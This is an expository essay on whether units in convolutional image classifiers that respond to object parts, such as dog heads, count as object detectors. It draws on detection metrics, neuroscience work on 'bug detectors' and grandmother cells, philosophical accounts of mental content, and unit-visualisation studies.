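# Object Detection versus Classification in Convolutional Networks: Do Features That Fire on Object Parts Amount to Detection?

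## Classification, localisation and detection as tasks

Image classification and object detection are two tasks in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures. A classifier names what a picture contains, while a detector finds every object of the kinds it covers and puts a box around each one. Convolutional neural networks, which learn their own image filters from examples, can do either task, and networks built for the two have much in common. Researchers find units that respond strongly to dog heads, wheels or lamps inside networks that have only learned to classify. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes such units as behaving like object detectors, but whether they count as detectors depends on what detection requires.

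### One photograph, four answers

Take a photograph of three dogs in a garden. Two lie close together beside a cushion and the third stands apart.

In classification, an algorithm only has to name what an image shows, such as "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules of the yearly contest that set the standard for this task. Each photograph had one label out of 1,000. An algorithm could make five guesses, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and nothing in the image would show which of the two the annotators had picked. If any guess matched the label, the algorithm earned the same mark whether the photograph showed three dogs, one dog or half a dog at the edge of the frame.

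Localisation also requires the object's position. The algorithm must return "dog" with one box that fits any one of the three dogs well, and there is no penalty for ignoring the other two. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, state that the task assumes the image shows an object of a single class and that the output is a box or mask around it.

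For an image with three target objects, detection requires exactly three boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The algorithm does not receive the number of objects in advance, and an image may contain none.

Segmentation labels pixels instead of drawing boxes around objects. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) distinguish two versions of it. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a category, so the two dogs lying together become a single region labelled "dog", while instance segmentation outlines each dog separately. Their COCO dataset has instance outlines for 2.5 million objects.

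Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) entered one network design for all three ImageNet tasks. *OverFeat*, their paper, ranks classification, localisation and detection in rising order of difficulty, with each task forming part of the next. Early results fit that order. The network that won in 2012 missed the right name in 16.4% of test images, with five guesses allowed, and failed at localisation in 34.2%. Correct localisation also requires the right name, so in roughly one image in six the network had the name right but the box wrong.

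Localisation is easy in most ImageNet classification photographs because they show a large object near the centre, and a box around the entire frame counts as correct whenever the object fills more than half of it. COCO images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet. In scenes with many objects, a network can name an object correctly without locating it.

### From pixels to activation maps

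A convolutional network starts from a grid of pixel values. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, and adds up the 25 products and a constant. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. This operation is called convolution, and the grid of results is called an activation map. The network in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998), which read handwritten characters, used six filters in its first layer to produce six 28 by 28 maps from a 32 by 32 image.

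Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the input image shifts the feature map by the same amount and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The architecture therefore preserves location in the map without any training.

LeCun et al. use "unit" to mean a single position on a feature map. In the debate about object detectors, the word usually means either a whole channel (one filter and the full map it produces) or one neuron in a fully connected layer.

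After a convolution, the network typically sets negative values to zero. The next layer applies filters to all the resulting maps, so its units can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier units responded to. Edges combine into corners, and corners into textures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a unit in the fourth layer of an eight-layer classifier that responded to dog faces.

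The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it, and it grows from layer to layer. For a simple chain of L layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r:

r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L

Here k(l) is the width of the filter in layer l, and s(l) is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. Suppose a network has a convolution of width 3 and stride 1, then a layer of width 2 and stride 2, then another convolution of width 3. The receptive field is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide.

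Real classifiers have much larger receptive fields. The same authors give 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, three widely used networks, while neighbouring positions on the final map are 32 pixels apart in all three. With a common input size of 224 by 224, an activation on ResNet-50's final map can depend on any pixel in the picture. Pixels near the centre of the field carry more weight, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the region with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical field. A high value at one position is still a rough guide to where the evidence lies, but a poor guide to how far the object extends.

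### What pooling discards

Most classifiers shrink their feature maps between convolutions. LeCun et al. averaged each 2-by-2 block into one value, which halves the number of rows and columns, to deliberately reduce the precision with which features are located. They argued that only the rough arrangement of features matters, and that keeping their exact positions could do harm because these vary from one example to the next. A seven, for instance, has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down.

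Many later networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block instead of the average. It discards that value's position within the block and any weaker responses, so two dog noses that fall within one block produce a single number. Max pooling therefore has no inverse. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to run a network backwards, from a unit's activation to the pixels that produced it, so they had to store the position of each maximum separately during the forward pass.

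Only the layout of the blocks still indicates position. The last maps in Zeiler and Fergus's network, one for each of 256 units, are a coarse 6 by 6, but a dog on the left of the picture and a dog on the right can still produce responses in different columns.

The larger loss comes at the very end, where the network turns its maps into one score per class. In the design that Zhou and colleagues studied, it averages each map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Write f(k, x, y) for the activation of unit k at position (x, y), N for the number of positions and w(k, c) for the learned weight that links unit k to class c. Then:

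F(k) = (1/N) × Σ f(k, x, y), summed over all positions

S(c) = Σ w(k, c) × F(k), summed over all units

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(j)), summed over all classes j

S(c) is the score for class c. The last line, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Shuffling the positions on the final maps does not change S(dog). The average is also the same for one dog with a response of 9 as for three dogs with a response of 3 each. If the network takes a global maximum in place of the average, the strongest response alone determines F(k). Zeiler and Fergus's classifier instead feeds all 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position and can therefore use location, but it still outputs one number per class.

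A classifier's output does not include location information, but the feature maps in the layers just below it do. A claim that a classifier already detects objects must therefore be about those maps, or about something computed from them.

### Overlap, hits and false alarms

To mark a box as right or wrong, benchmarks compare it with a box that a person has drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For two regions A and B:

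IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A box of the right size but shifted left by a third of its width scores 0.5, the usual threshold for counting a box as correct.

A fixed IoU threshold is especially strict for small objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10-pixel object inside a 20-by-20-pixel detection. The detection is off by about five pixels in each dimension, which is no worse than the average human annotator, but its IoU is only 100/400 = 0.25. ImageNet therefore lowered the threshold for objects smaller than roughly 25 by 25 pixels.

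With a pass mark in place, one can count. A true positive (TP) is a correct response and a false positive (FP) is a response with nothing behind it. A false negative (FN) is an object that got no correct response, and a true negative (TN) is an empty case that rightly drew none. From these come three ratios:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken responses, but a unit can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 photographs contain a dog, and that a unit responds to 9 of those 10 and to 50 of the other 990. Its recall is 0.9 and its false-alarm rate is 50/990, about 5%. Its precision is 9/59, about 15%, so most of the photographs it responds to contain no dog.

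Testing a unit on whole photographs gives counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A detector has no natural count of true negatives, because a picture contains a vast number of possible boxes without a dog and the total depends on which boxes one chooses to count. Detection benchmarks therefore use precision and recall, which do not require true negatives.

### How a detector is scored

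A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and the scoring procedure takes the boxes in order from most to least confident. It compares each box with the dogs not yet matched to an earlier box. If the box overlaps any of them with an IoU of 0.5 or more, the procedure matches it to the dog with the highest IoU and counts a true positive. Otherwise the box is a false positive. Any dog still unmatched at the end is a miss.

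Suppose a detector returns four boxes for the garden photograph:

| Rank | Confidence | What the box covers | IoU with that object | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | First dog | 0.85 | True positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | First dog again | 0.75 | False positive (duplicate) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Second dog | 0.70 | True positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
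| 4 | 0.60 | Cushion | Not a dog | False positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

The second box fits its dog perfectly well. It is an error all the same, because each dog can be claimed only once.

Average precision (AP) condenses the last two columns into one number. In its simplest form it weights the precision P(n) at each rank n by the gain in recall R(n) at that rank:

AP = Σ (R(n) − R(n−1)) × P(n)

This gives 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.56 here, compared with 0.67 without the duplicate. The cushion has no effect because it ranks below every correct box. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, point out that a mistake does not lower the score if its confidence is below that of every correct detection. The third dog got no box, which lowers the score however the boxes are ranked.

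A benchmark pools the boxes from all its test images, computes AP for each class and averages the results to get mAP. COCO is stricter about fit than the 0.5 rule. Its scoring code, in the version distributed with the EasyCV software library, uses ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and reads precision at 101 levels of recall. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP out of 100 on COCO for a current family of fast convolutional detectors, depending on model size.

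A detector can box the same dog twice. Hosang and colleagues attribute this to the way most detectors score many candidate boxes independently. Two boxes that overlap heavily contain almost the same pixels, so both get a high score. Training makes this worse because it usually counts slightly displaced boxes as correct examples too.

The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression. The algorithm accepts the box with the highest score, deletes every remaining box that overlaps it by more than a fixed amount, and repeats with what is left. This works well for the dog that stands apart, but the two that lie together are harder. If their true boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 deletes the box for one of them. A cut-off of 0.7 keeps both, but also keeps any duplicate that overlaps the accepted box by less than 0.7.

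Hosang and colleagues argue that a detector can do without this clean-up step only if its training loss penalises double detections and it processes neighbouring candidates jointly, so that it can tell when two of them cover one object. Some newer detectors, including YOLO26, train a branch of the network to make a single matched prediction per object, but Jocher and colleagues note that most convolutional detectors still rely on suppression. Training on image labels involves no such penalty, and a second response to the same dog helps if it raises the score for "dog".

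### A response on the head

Return to the third dog, the one without a box. Its true box is 200 by 150 pixels, or 30,000 in all. Suppose that a unit in a classifier responds strongly to this dog, and that the response covers the head and nothing else, a square of 60 by 60 pixels inside the true box. The intersection is then the head and the union is the whole dog:

IoU = 3,600 / 30,000 = 0.12

The intersection-over-union threshold is 0.5. A box inside the dog's box would need at least 15,000 pixels to reach it, more than four times the area of the head. The head box therefore counts as a false positive and the dog counts as missed, even though the response was on the dog. The false positive lowers AP more when its confidence is high. If the duplicate is removed from the list above and the head box is ranked first, AP falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

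The classifier, meanwhile, is right. It answers "dog", and there is a dog.

Real networks behave like this. Sermanet and colleagues ran a classifier over many windows of an image and observed that a window may contain a clearly recognisable part of an object, such as a dog's head, which gives decent classification but poor localisation and detection. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The classifier output "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

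Lowering the overlap threshold to 0.1 would count the head box as a correct detection, but it would also accept a patch of flank or a box ten times too large, and it would not address duplicates. The response itself is not inaccurate, since the same 60-by-60 square could earn full marks on a benchmark with "dog head" as a class. What must be added to a response on the head to detect the dog?

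## What it means to call a unit an object detector

Researchers use the word "detector" in at least four senses, and a unit can qualify in one sense but not in a stricter one. The sense determines what else a unit that responds on the head would need to do to count as a detector.

### Preference, presence, position and task

In the weakest sense, a unit is a dog detector if the images that activate it most strongly show dogs. This is easy to check by running a large set of images through the network, sorting them by the unit's strongest response to each, and looking at the top of the list.

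Marking an object's presence is a stricter requirement. There must be some threshold that the unit's strongest response exceeds in most images with a dog and in few images without one, so dog images that draw weak responses count against the unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, describe a unit in AlexNet that prefers monarch butterflies but does not meet this requirement. Of the 60 images that drew its strongest responses, 59 show monarchs. But the test set had 1,241 monarchs, and 72 of them drew no response. A threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 95% of the monarchs, and a much lower one admits many images of other things.

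Position requires that, within an image, the high values on the unit's activation map lie over the dog. A unit can signal that a dog is present without meeting this requirement. The classifier's final score for "dog" may separate images with dogs from images without them very well, but it is a single number with no map. If every dog in a collection of photographs is on a lead, a unit that responds to leads could also mark the presence of dogs perfectly, even though its activation peaks beside the dog.

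The full detection task, as benchmarks score it, requires one box, a class and a confidence for every dog. A map with a bright patch on each dog's head gives position but falls short of this task. It does not show how far each body extends, and it may have only one patch for two dogs whose heads touch.

Detecting objects doesn't require units that respond selectively to them. A system could draw a box around every dog even if none of its units responded selectively to dogs, because the evidence could lie in a pattern across many units that each respond to a mixture of things.

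### Frogs and grandmothers

The practice of naming a cell after the stimulus it responds to most strongly comes from neuroscience. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of frogs. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that these would not reveal what the eye does, so they also showed the frogs shapes and things a frog would eat or flee from. They set a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye and moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet held outside.

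They found four main types of fibre, which responded to sharp edges, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. They thought the convexity fibres were the most remarkable. Such a fibre responded when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, and kept responding if the object stopped there. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It responded well when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

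Lettvin and colleagues were open that this is preference. They took each fibre to measure the quality that excites it most, and named it after that quality. They thought it hardly possible to chart the response to every pattern, because moving patterns vary in too many ways. Yet in their own tests, some stimuli that look nothing like a bug also drew responses. A dark square wider than the fibre's field drew a good response when it entered corner first, but none when it entered edge first.

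The fibres lie in no useful order within the nerve, so a fibre's place there indicates little about where in the visual field its stimulus is. In the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, each of the four types of fibre ends in its own sheet. Every sheet forms a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. Where a fibre ends therefore indicates the position of its stimulus, much as a unit's place in the grid does in a convolutional network. Lettvin and colleagues also conjectured that later processing in the brain, not the bug fibres themselves, might pick out single objects. They suggested that a region where the four responses stay nearly the same, surrounded by regions where they differ, probably belongs to one object.

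*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) notes that the physiologist Horace Barlow wrote of "bug detectors" in the frog's retina in 1953, to little notice. Even so, Barlow recalls in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he did not at first believe much of what Lettvin's group reported. *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) set out his general theory as five "dogmas". One holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. Another holds that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

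The dogma about certainty claims much more than that a neuron prefers a feature. If a strong response makes the feature nearly certain, the neuron has high precision at high firing rates. It could still miss most instances, as the butterfly unit does, so even under this dogma a weak response would not show that the feature is absent. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* quotes a different objection from David Marr, another vision researcher, that an account of what single cells do leaves out the theory of what the system computes. Knowing what excites a cell does not settle whether the system classifies objects or detects them.

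The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. According to Gross, Lettvin coined the term in a lecture around 1969, in a tall tale about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, whether she is "animate or stuffed", upside down or drawn in caricature. After the surgeon removes them all, the patient can still think of mothers in general but not of his own. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967, calling them "gnostic" neurons.

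Gross's group then found neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to faces or hands. For some time these were the best evidence for grandmother cells, but Gross concedes that they do not fit the strict definition. Even the most selective face cells usually also respond, though more weakly, to a variety of faces. They look more like members of an ensemble, in which a pattern across many cells identifies a particular face. Barlow took a position in between, arguing that one cell was too few to represent everything about a percept and proposing a small group of "cardinal" cells instead. The name reflects the fact that cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

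*Grandmother cells* (2016) adds an argument from brain damage: there are no reported cases of people losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, as the surgeon's patient did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if thousands of redundant cells stand for the same grandmother, an injury would have to destroy nearly all of them and spare their neighbours. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* discusses human neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and notes that the term needs a more precise definition before anyone can say whether these are grandmother cells.

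### From a dog head to a detected dog

For a unit in a classifier, the case for the name "object detector" runs roughly as follows:

1. The images that excite the unit most show dog heads.
2. So the unit responds to dog heads.
3. A dog head appears in a picture when, and only when, a dog does.
4. The peak of the activation map marks where the head is.
5. The network uses the unit's response.
6. So the network detects dogs.

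Gale and colleagues recorded responses to about 720,000 photographs, so the top 60 images in the opening premise are only one in 12,000. Even if all 60 show dog heads, the unit may respond almost as strongly to many other things. The premise is safe enough as a statement about those 60 images, provided one claims no more than preference.

A list of images sorted by how strongly a unit responds, with dog heads at the top, is not enough to show that the heads drive the response. Two eyes and a nose are also three dark blobs on a lighter background, and the unit may respond to the blobs. Gale and colleagues think their butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are merely more common in monarchs than in other classes. The best test is the one Lettvin and colleagues used on the frog, which is to keep the supposed trigger, vary everything else, and see whether the unit still responds. A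 unit that passes can be described as responding to dog heads.

Dogs and dog heads do not always appear together in images, since dogs turn away from the camera and toy dogs have heads. A correlation between them is enough for classification, because a unit that responds to paws or tails can make up for a hidden head. Detection requires more, because the parts have to match the objects one to one. Heads mostly meet this requirement because each dog has only one, but wheels do not. A row of ten bicycles can show twenty wheels, and a map of wheel responses does not show which two belong to the same bicycle.

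The peak may also be misleading, because receptive fields in deep networks are so large that the lead or the grass could contribute to a high value over the head. Still, the centre of the field has the most influence, so a peak will tend to lie near its cause. One can also compare the peaks with labelled parts. Even a perfectly placed peak gives only a point, while a bounding box needs four numbers. Points might be enough for counting sheep scattered across a field.

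A unit can respond reliably to dog heads and still have almost no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Researchers can test whether the network uses the unit by switching it off and checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing dogs. If it does, the network used the unit. But a classifier only outputs labels, so this test shows that the unit helped label dogs and doesn't show whether it helped locate each one.

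Even if every premise is true, the conclusion extends a claim about one unit to the whole network, and it treats indicating an object's presence and position as the full detection task. In the best case, an image of three dogs produces three peaks in the unit's activation map. A further step must then choose a threshold, separate the peaks, estimate each dog's extent and assign a confidence to each box.

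A defender can answer that turning the map into boxes is trivial, and that if a few lines of code can do it, the network had already detected the object. The strength of this argument depends on what the extra step contributes. A fixed threshold adds very little, so if it yields good boxes, most of the information needed to draw them was already in the map. But a box predictor trained on thousands of hand-drawn boxes may supply information about the object's extent that the map lacked.

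### Five awkward photographs

The four senses differ most clearly on unusual pictures. The table gives the expected behavior of a unit that responds to the named part, along with the correct image-level and box-level answers.

| Photograph | Response of a part unit | Is the object present? | Correct detection output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with its head behind a curtain | Head unit stays low | Yes | One cat box |
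| Two overlapping dogs | Two peaks if both heads show clearly, perhaps one if not | Yes | Two dog boxes |
| Loose wheel on a garage floor | Wheel unit responds strongly | No car | No car box |
| Dog's face with eyes, nose and mouth rearranged | Eye unit responds; a unit for whole faces may not | Depends on the labelling rule | Depends on the labelling rule |
| Dog on a poster | Head unit responds | Depends on the labelling rule | Depends on the labelling rule |

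In the photograph of the hidden cat, the head unit does not fire, but the network may still recognize the cat from its tail and fur. The unit is a bad cat detector in the presence sense, at least for this photograph, but it would be unfair to call it a bad head detector, since no head is visible.

A unit can still indicate that a dog is present when two dogs overlap, because one activation peak is enough. It could separate dog pictures from all others without error and still never distinguish one dog from two. Only the full detection task requires a separate output for each dog.

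A scrambled face tests whether the network responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence. If the eyes, nose and mouth each excite their own unit, a classifier that averages its final feature maps over all positions may score the scrambled face about as high as a normal one. A unit whose receptive field covers the whole face could respond to the arrangement, depending on what the network learned.

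Whether a unit's response counts as correct depends on the label we give the unit, even when its behaviour stays the same. The wheel unit fires on a wheel lying on a garage floor just as it does on a wheel attached to a car. Its response to the loose wheel is a hit if the unit is labelled "wheel" and a false alarm if it is labelled "car". The same applies to pictures of objects, such as the poster. The cells in Lettvin's tale respond as readily to a photograph of the mother as to the mother herself, and a benchmark could reasonably either count a printed dog as a dog or exclude it.

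### A cat detector that errs, or a detector of something broader?

A unit that responds to both cats and raccoons can be called a cat detector that makes mistakes or an accurate detector of cats and raccoons. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue between John and Steve, raises this problem for research on the insides of trained networks. Much of that research looks for activations that correlate with something in the input. But if a unit represents whatever correlates with it, each apparent mistake becomes part of what it represents. Someone who glimpses a cow at night and takes it for a horse has then correctly registered a "horse, or cow at night". In Steve's view, a classifier that labels a raccoon "cat" is wrong only by a standard that people apply to it.

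Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits the name to Jerry Fodor and gives the example of foxes in poor light setting off a mental symbol for dogs. The problem is to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or fox". *Covariance II* adds the reverse problem, that some cats fail to set off the cat symbol. In detection terms, the foxes are false alarms and the unnoticed cats are misses, but we can count either only after deciding what the symbol is for.

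Fred Dretske tried to ground that decision in natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains his starting point. A response R indicates a state of affairs C if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

On Dretske's definition, a unit indicates cats under given conditions only if it responds to nothing else, which is the same as a precision of 1. A doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it, and stops doing so once squirrels learn to ring it too. Likewise, a unit that also responds to raccoons under those conditions does not indicate cats at all, so its response to a raccoon cannot count as an error. Dretske therefore added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it acquires this function through selection or learning. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping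 blood. In the same way, a unit could have the function of indicating cats and fail to perform it when it responds to a raccoon.

For networks, John suggests, this would mean looking at what training optimised an activation to do, as well as what it does now. He offers this as one approach, not necessarily the right one, and Dretske himself saw a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up to their deaths. One could say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is, or that their function is only to indicate magnetic north, in which case they worked perfectly. The bacteria's evolutionary history fits both descriptions equally well. Likewise, if cats and whiskers always occur together in a set of training photographs, training gives no ground for choosing "cat"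 over "whiskers" as the unit's function.

Dretske addressed this problem by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to recognise the same thing, so that its response could not stand for any fixed list of cues. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it stops learning. Much the same objection applies to a classifier whose weights no longer change, since it can't learn new cues either.

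Training penalises errors in a classifier's output, so no individual unit has to detect anything reliably. One comment on the forum dialogue suggests that perfect recognition could be built from components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in a suitable arrangement. Another says that later layers may correct a cat unit's mistakes, so the network may still classify accurately even if the unit is flawed. The same commenter warns that the method that found the "cat" feature may be at fault. This is a greater concern for features that a separate algorithm extracts than for a single channel, whose values one can read directly.

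Another commenter rejects appeals to purpose and proposes that a response is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, such as expecting to see a horse when the light comes on. This test suits classifiers rather well, because anyone with the label can check the network's answer. If the unit responds to a raccoon, the network is wrong if it answers "cat", but the response caused no error if it answers "raccoon". The test finds errors in the network's answers, but it does not establish what the unit itself represents.

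The philosophical question of which causes fix a symbol's meaning remains open. The encyclopedia's article on causal theories reports no commonly agreed answer, and Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, judges that existing accounts fail before he offers his own. A benchmark can measure a unit without an answer, because its annotators decide which images contain a cat. A response to a raccoon is a false alarm because no annotator marked a cat there. On a benchmark, then, "cat detector" is shorthand for a unit that scores well against these cat labels.

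### How selective must a detector be?

Even with the labels fixed, calling a unit a detector requires deciding how many errors it may make. Gale and colleagues consider this ultimately a question of terminology and describe two possible standards. Under the strict one, only units with perfect recall and no false alarms qualify, the artificial counterpart of grandmother cells. Under the looser one, a unit qualifies if, at some threshold, it catches more members of the category than it misses and has more hits than false alarms. They accept that someone might defend an even lower standard, but they think "object detector" suggests more than finding 8% of a category before the first false alarm, the best result of any unit they examined in AlexNet.

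The looser standard amounts to requiring that recall and precision both exceed one half, so whether a unit meets it depends on how common the object is in the test set. The unit in the earlier example, which responded to 9 of 10 dog photographs and to 50 of the other 990, fails. In a set of 1,000 photographs with 500 dogs, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give it 450 hits and about 25 false alarms, and it would pass easily. Anyone who claims that a unit meets the standard therefore has to report the share of dogs in the test images.

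The choice of standard is therefore a choice about how to use the term "object detector", but whether a given unit meets a standard is a factual question. Both standards also concern only whether an object is present. A unit could meet the strict one by responding to every photograph with a dog and to no others, and still give a single response for both dogs by the cushion.

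## Pictures of what excites a unit most

Researchers often begin studying a unit by finding the images it responds to most strongly. They search a collection of photographs or use an algorithm to construct an image that maximizes the response. Both methods show the unit's preference, which is the weakest of the four senses of "detector". Some of the best-known claims that classifiers contain object detectors started from such pictures, so it matters how people made the pictures and how thoroughly they checked them.

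### Sorting real images

A photograph that excites a unit also contains much that did not excite it. To isolate what did, Zeiler and Fergus traced a single activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. At each layer, the procedure returns values to the positions of the stored maxima, sets negative values to zero and applies that layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, with each structure weighted by how much it contributed to the activation.

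For each unit in a random sample, they made one such picture for each of its nine strongest activations on a set of ImageNet photographs. Units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and some in the third responded to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had a unit for birds' legs as well as the one for dog faces. Some units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs in varied poses.

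The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects. Someone with only the photographs would probably have looked for a shared object in the foreground and found none.

The method reuses positions recorded from each photograph, so its output is a filtered version of that photograph and explains a single response. Zeiler and Fergus also checked a few examples by covering parts of the image, and the unit's activity fell sharply when they covered the structure shown in its picture.

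Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced R-CNN, a detector built on a convolutional network, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. To find out what the network's units had learned, they used one unit at a time "as if it were an object detector in its own right". They took about 10 million candidate boxes from images that the network had not trained on, sorted them by the unit's activation, removed overlapping boxes with non-maximum suppression and displayed the top 16.

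Girshick and colleagues showed the pictures that most excite each of six units. One unit responds to people, one to text and one to red blobs. Another responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots, as a unit for dark blobs would. They concluded that the network combines a few units tuned to particular classes with a representation of shape, texture, colour and material that is spread over many units.

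The network had first learned from ImageNet labels, but Girshick and colleagues then trained it further on boxes from PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 classes, so its units were not those of a pure classifier. The unit also did little of the detecting, because it only scored boxes that a separate algorithm had proposed, and people supplied the name by looking at the results. Girshick and colleagues sorted the boxes by score, which is also the first step in calculating average precision, but they stopped at the top 16 of 10 million boxes and did not count hits or misses.

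### Lamps and beds in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made the claim in their title, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, and did much more to support it. They compared two networks with essentially the same design as AlexNet. One had learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories from 1.3 million images, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million images. The scene network is the more interesting case because it was trained without labels for objects such as lamps or beds. If some of its units respond to lamps, it is probably because lamps help to tell scenes apart.

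"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first examines which objects the scene network relies on. Objects that people had outlined in photographs were removed one at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The "bedroom" classification therefore depends heavily on the pixels of the bed, but this alone does not require a bed unit, since the network could combine units that respond to pillows, headboards and folds of cloth.

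The next experiment measured how much of an image drives a unit. In the last convolutional layer after pooling, which has 256 units, the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues selected the photographs that activated it most from a set of 200,000 and made about 5,000 copies of each, hiding a different 11-by-11-pixel patch in every copy. They treated a patch as important if hiding it changed the activation a lot. The important regions averaged about 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the object network, roughly a seventh of the theoretical area.

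This makes it more plausible that a high activation lies close to its cause. But a bed often fills much of a bedroom photograph, so a single activation will usually reflect only part of the bed. The unit would have to respond at many neighbouring positions to cover the whole bed.

To name the units, Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images with the strongest responses, each with the region that excited the unit marked. The worker described the common theme in their own words, marked any images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers included three images that clearly did not belong to check that workers were paying attention. They call the share of images that fit the theme the unit's precision.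 About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the comparison of levels used only these units.

A detector's precision covers every response above a threshold, while this measure covers only the very strongest responses. The workers also chose each label after seeing the images, so they could pick whichever description fitted best. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined would have passed this test easily, even though it missed many monarchs.

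Many of the labels named objects. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people at different scales or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a different type. The authors counted another 115 of the 256 units that did not detect objects. They suggest that learning was incomplete or that these units represent scenes through textures and parts. In the object network, 15 units responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs or bodies. Because each lamp unit in the scene network responds to a particular type, no single unit is likely to find every lamp in a room, and a detector built from all six would need a rule for deciding when two units have responded to the same lamp.

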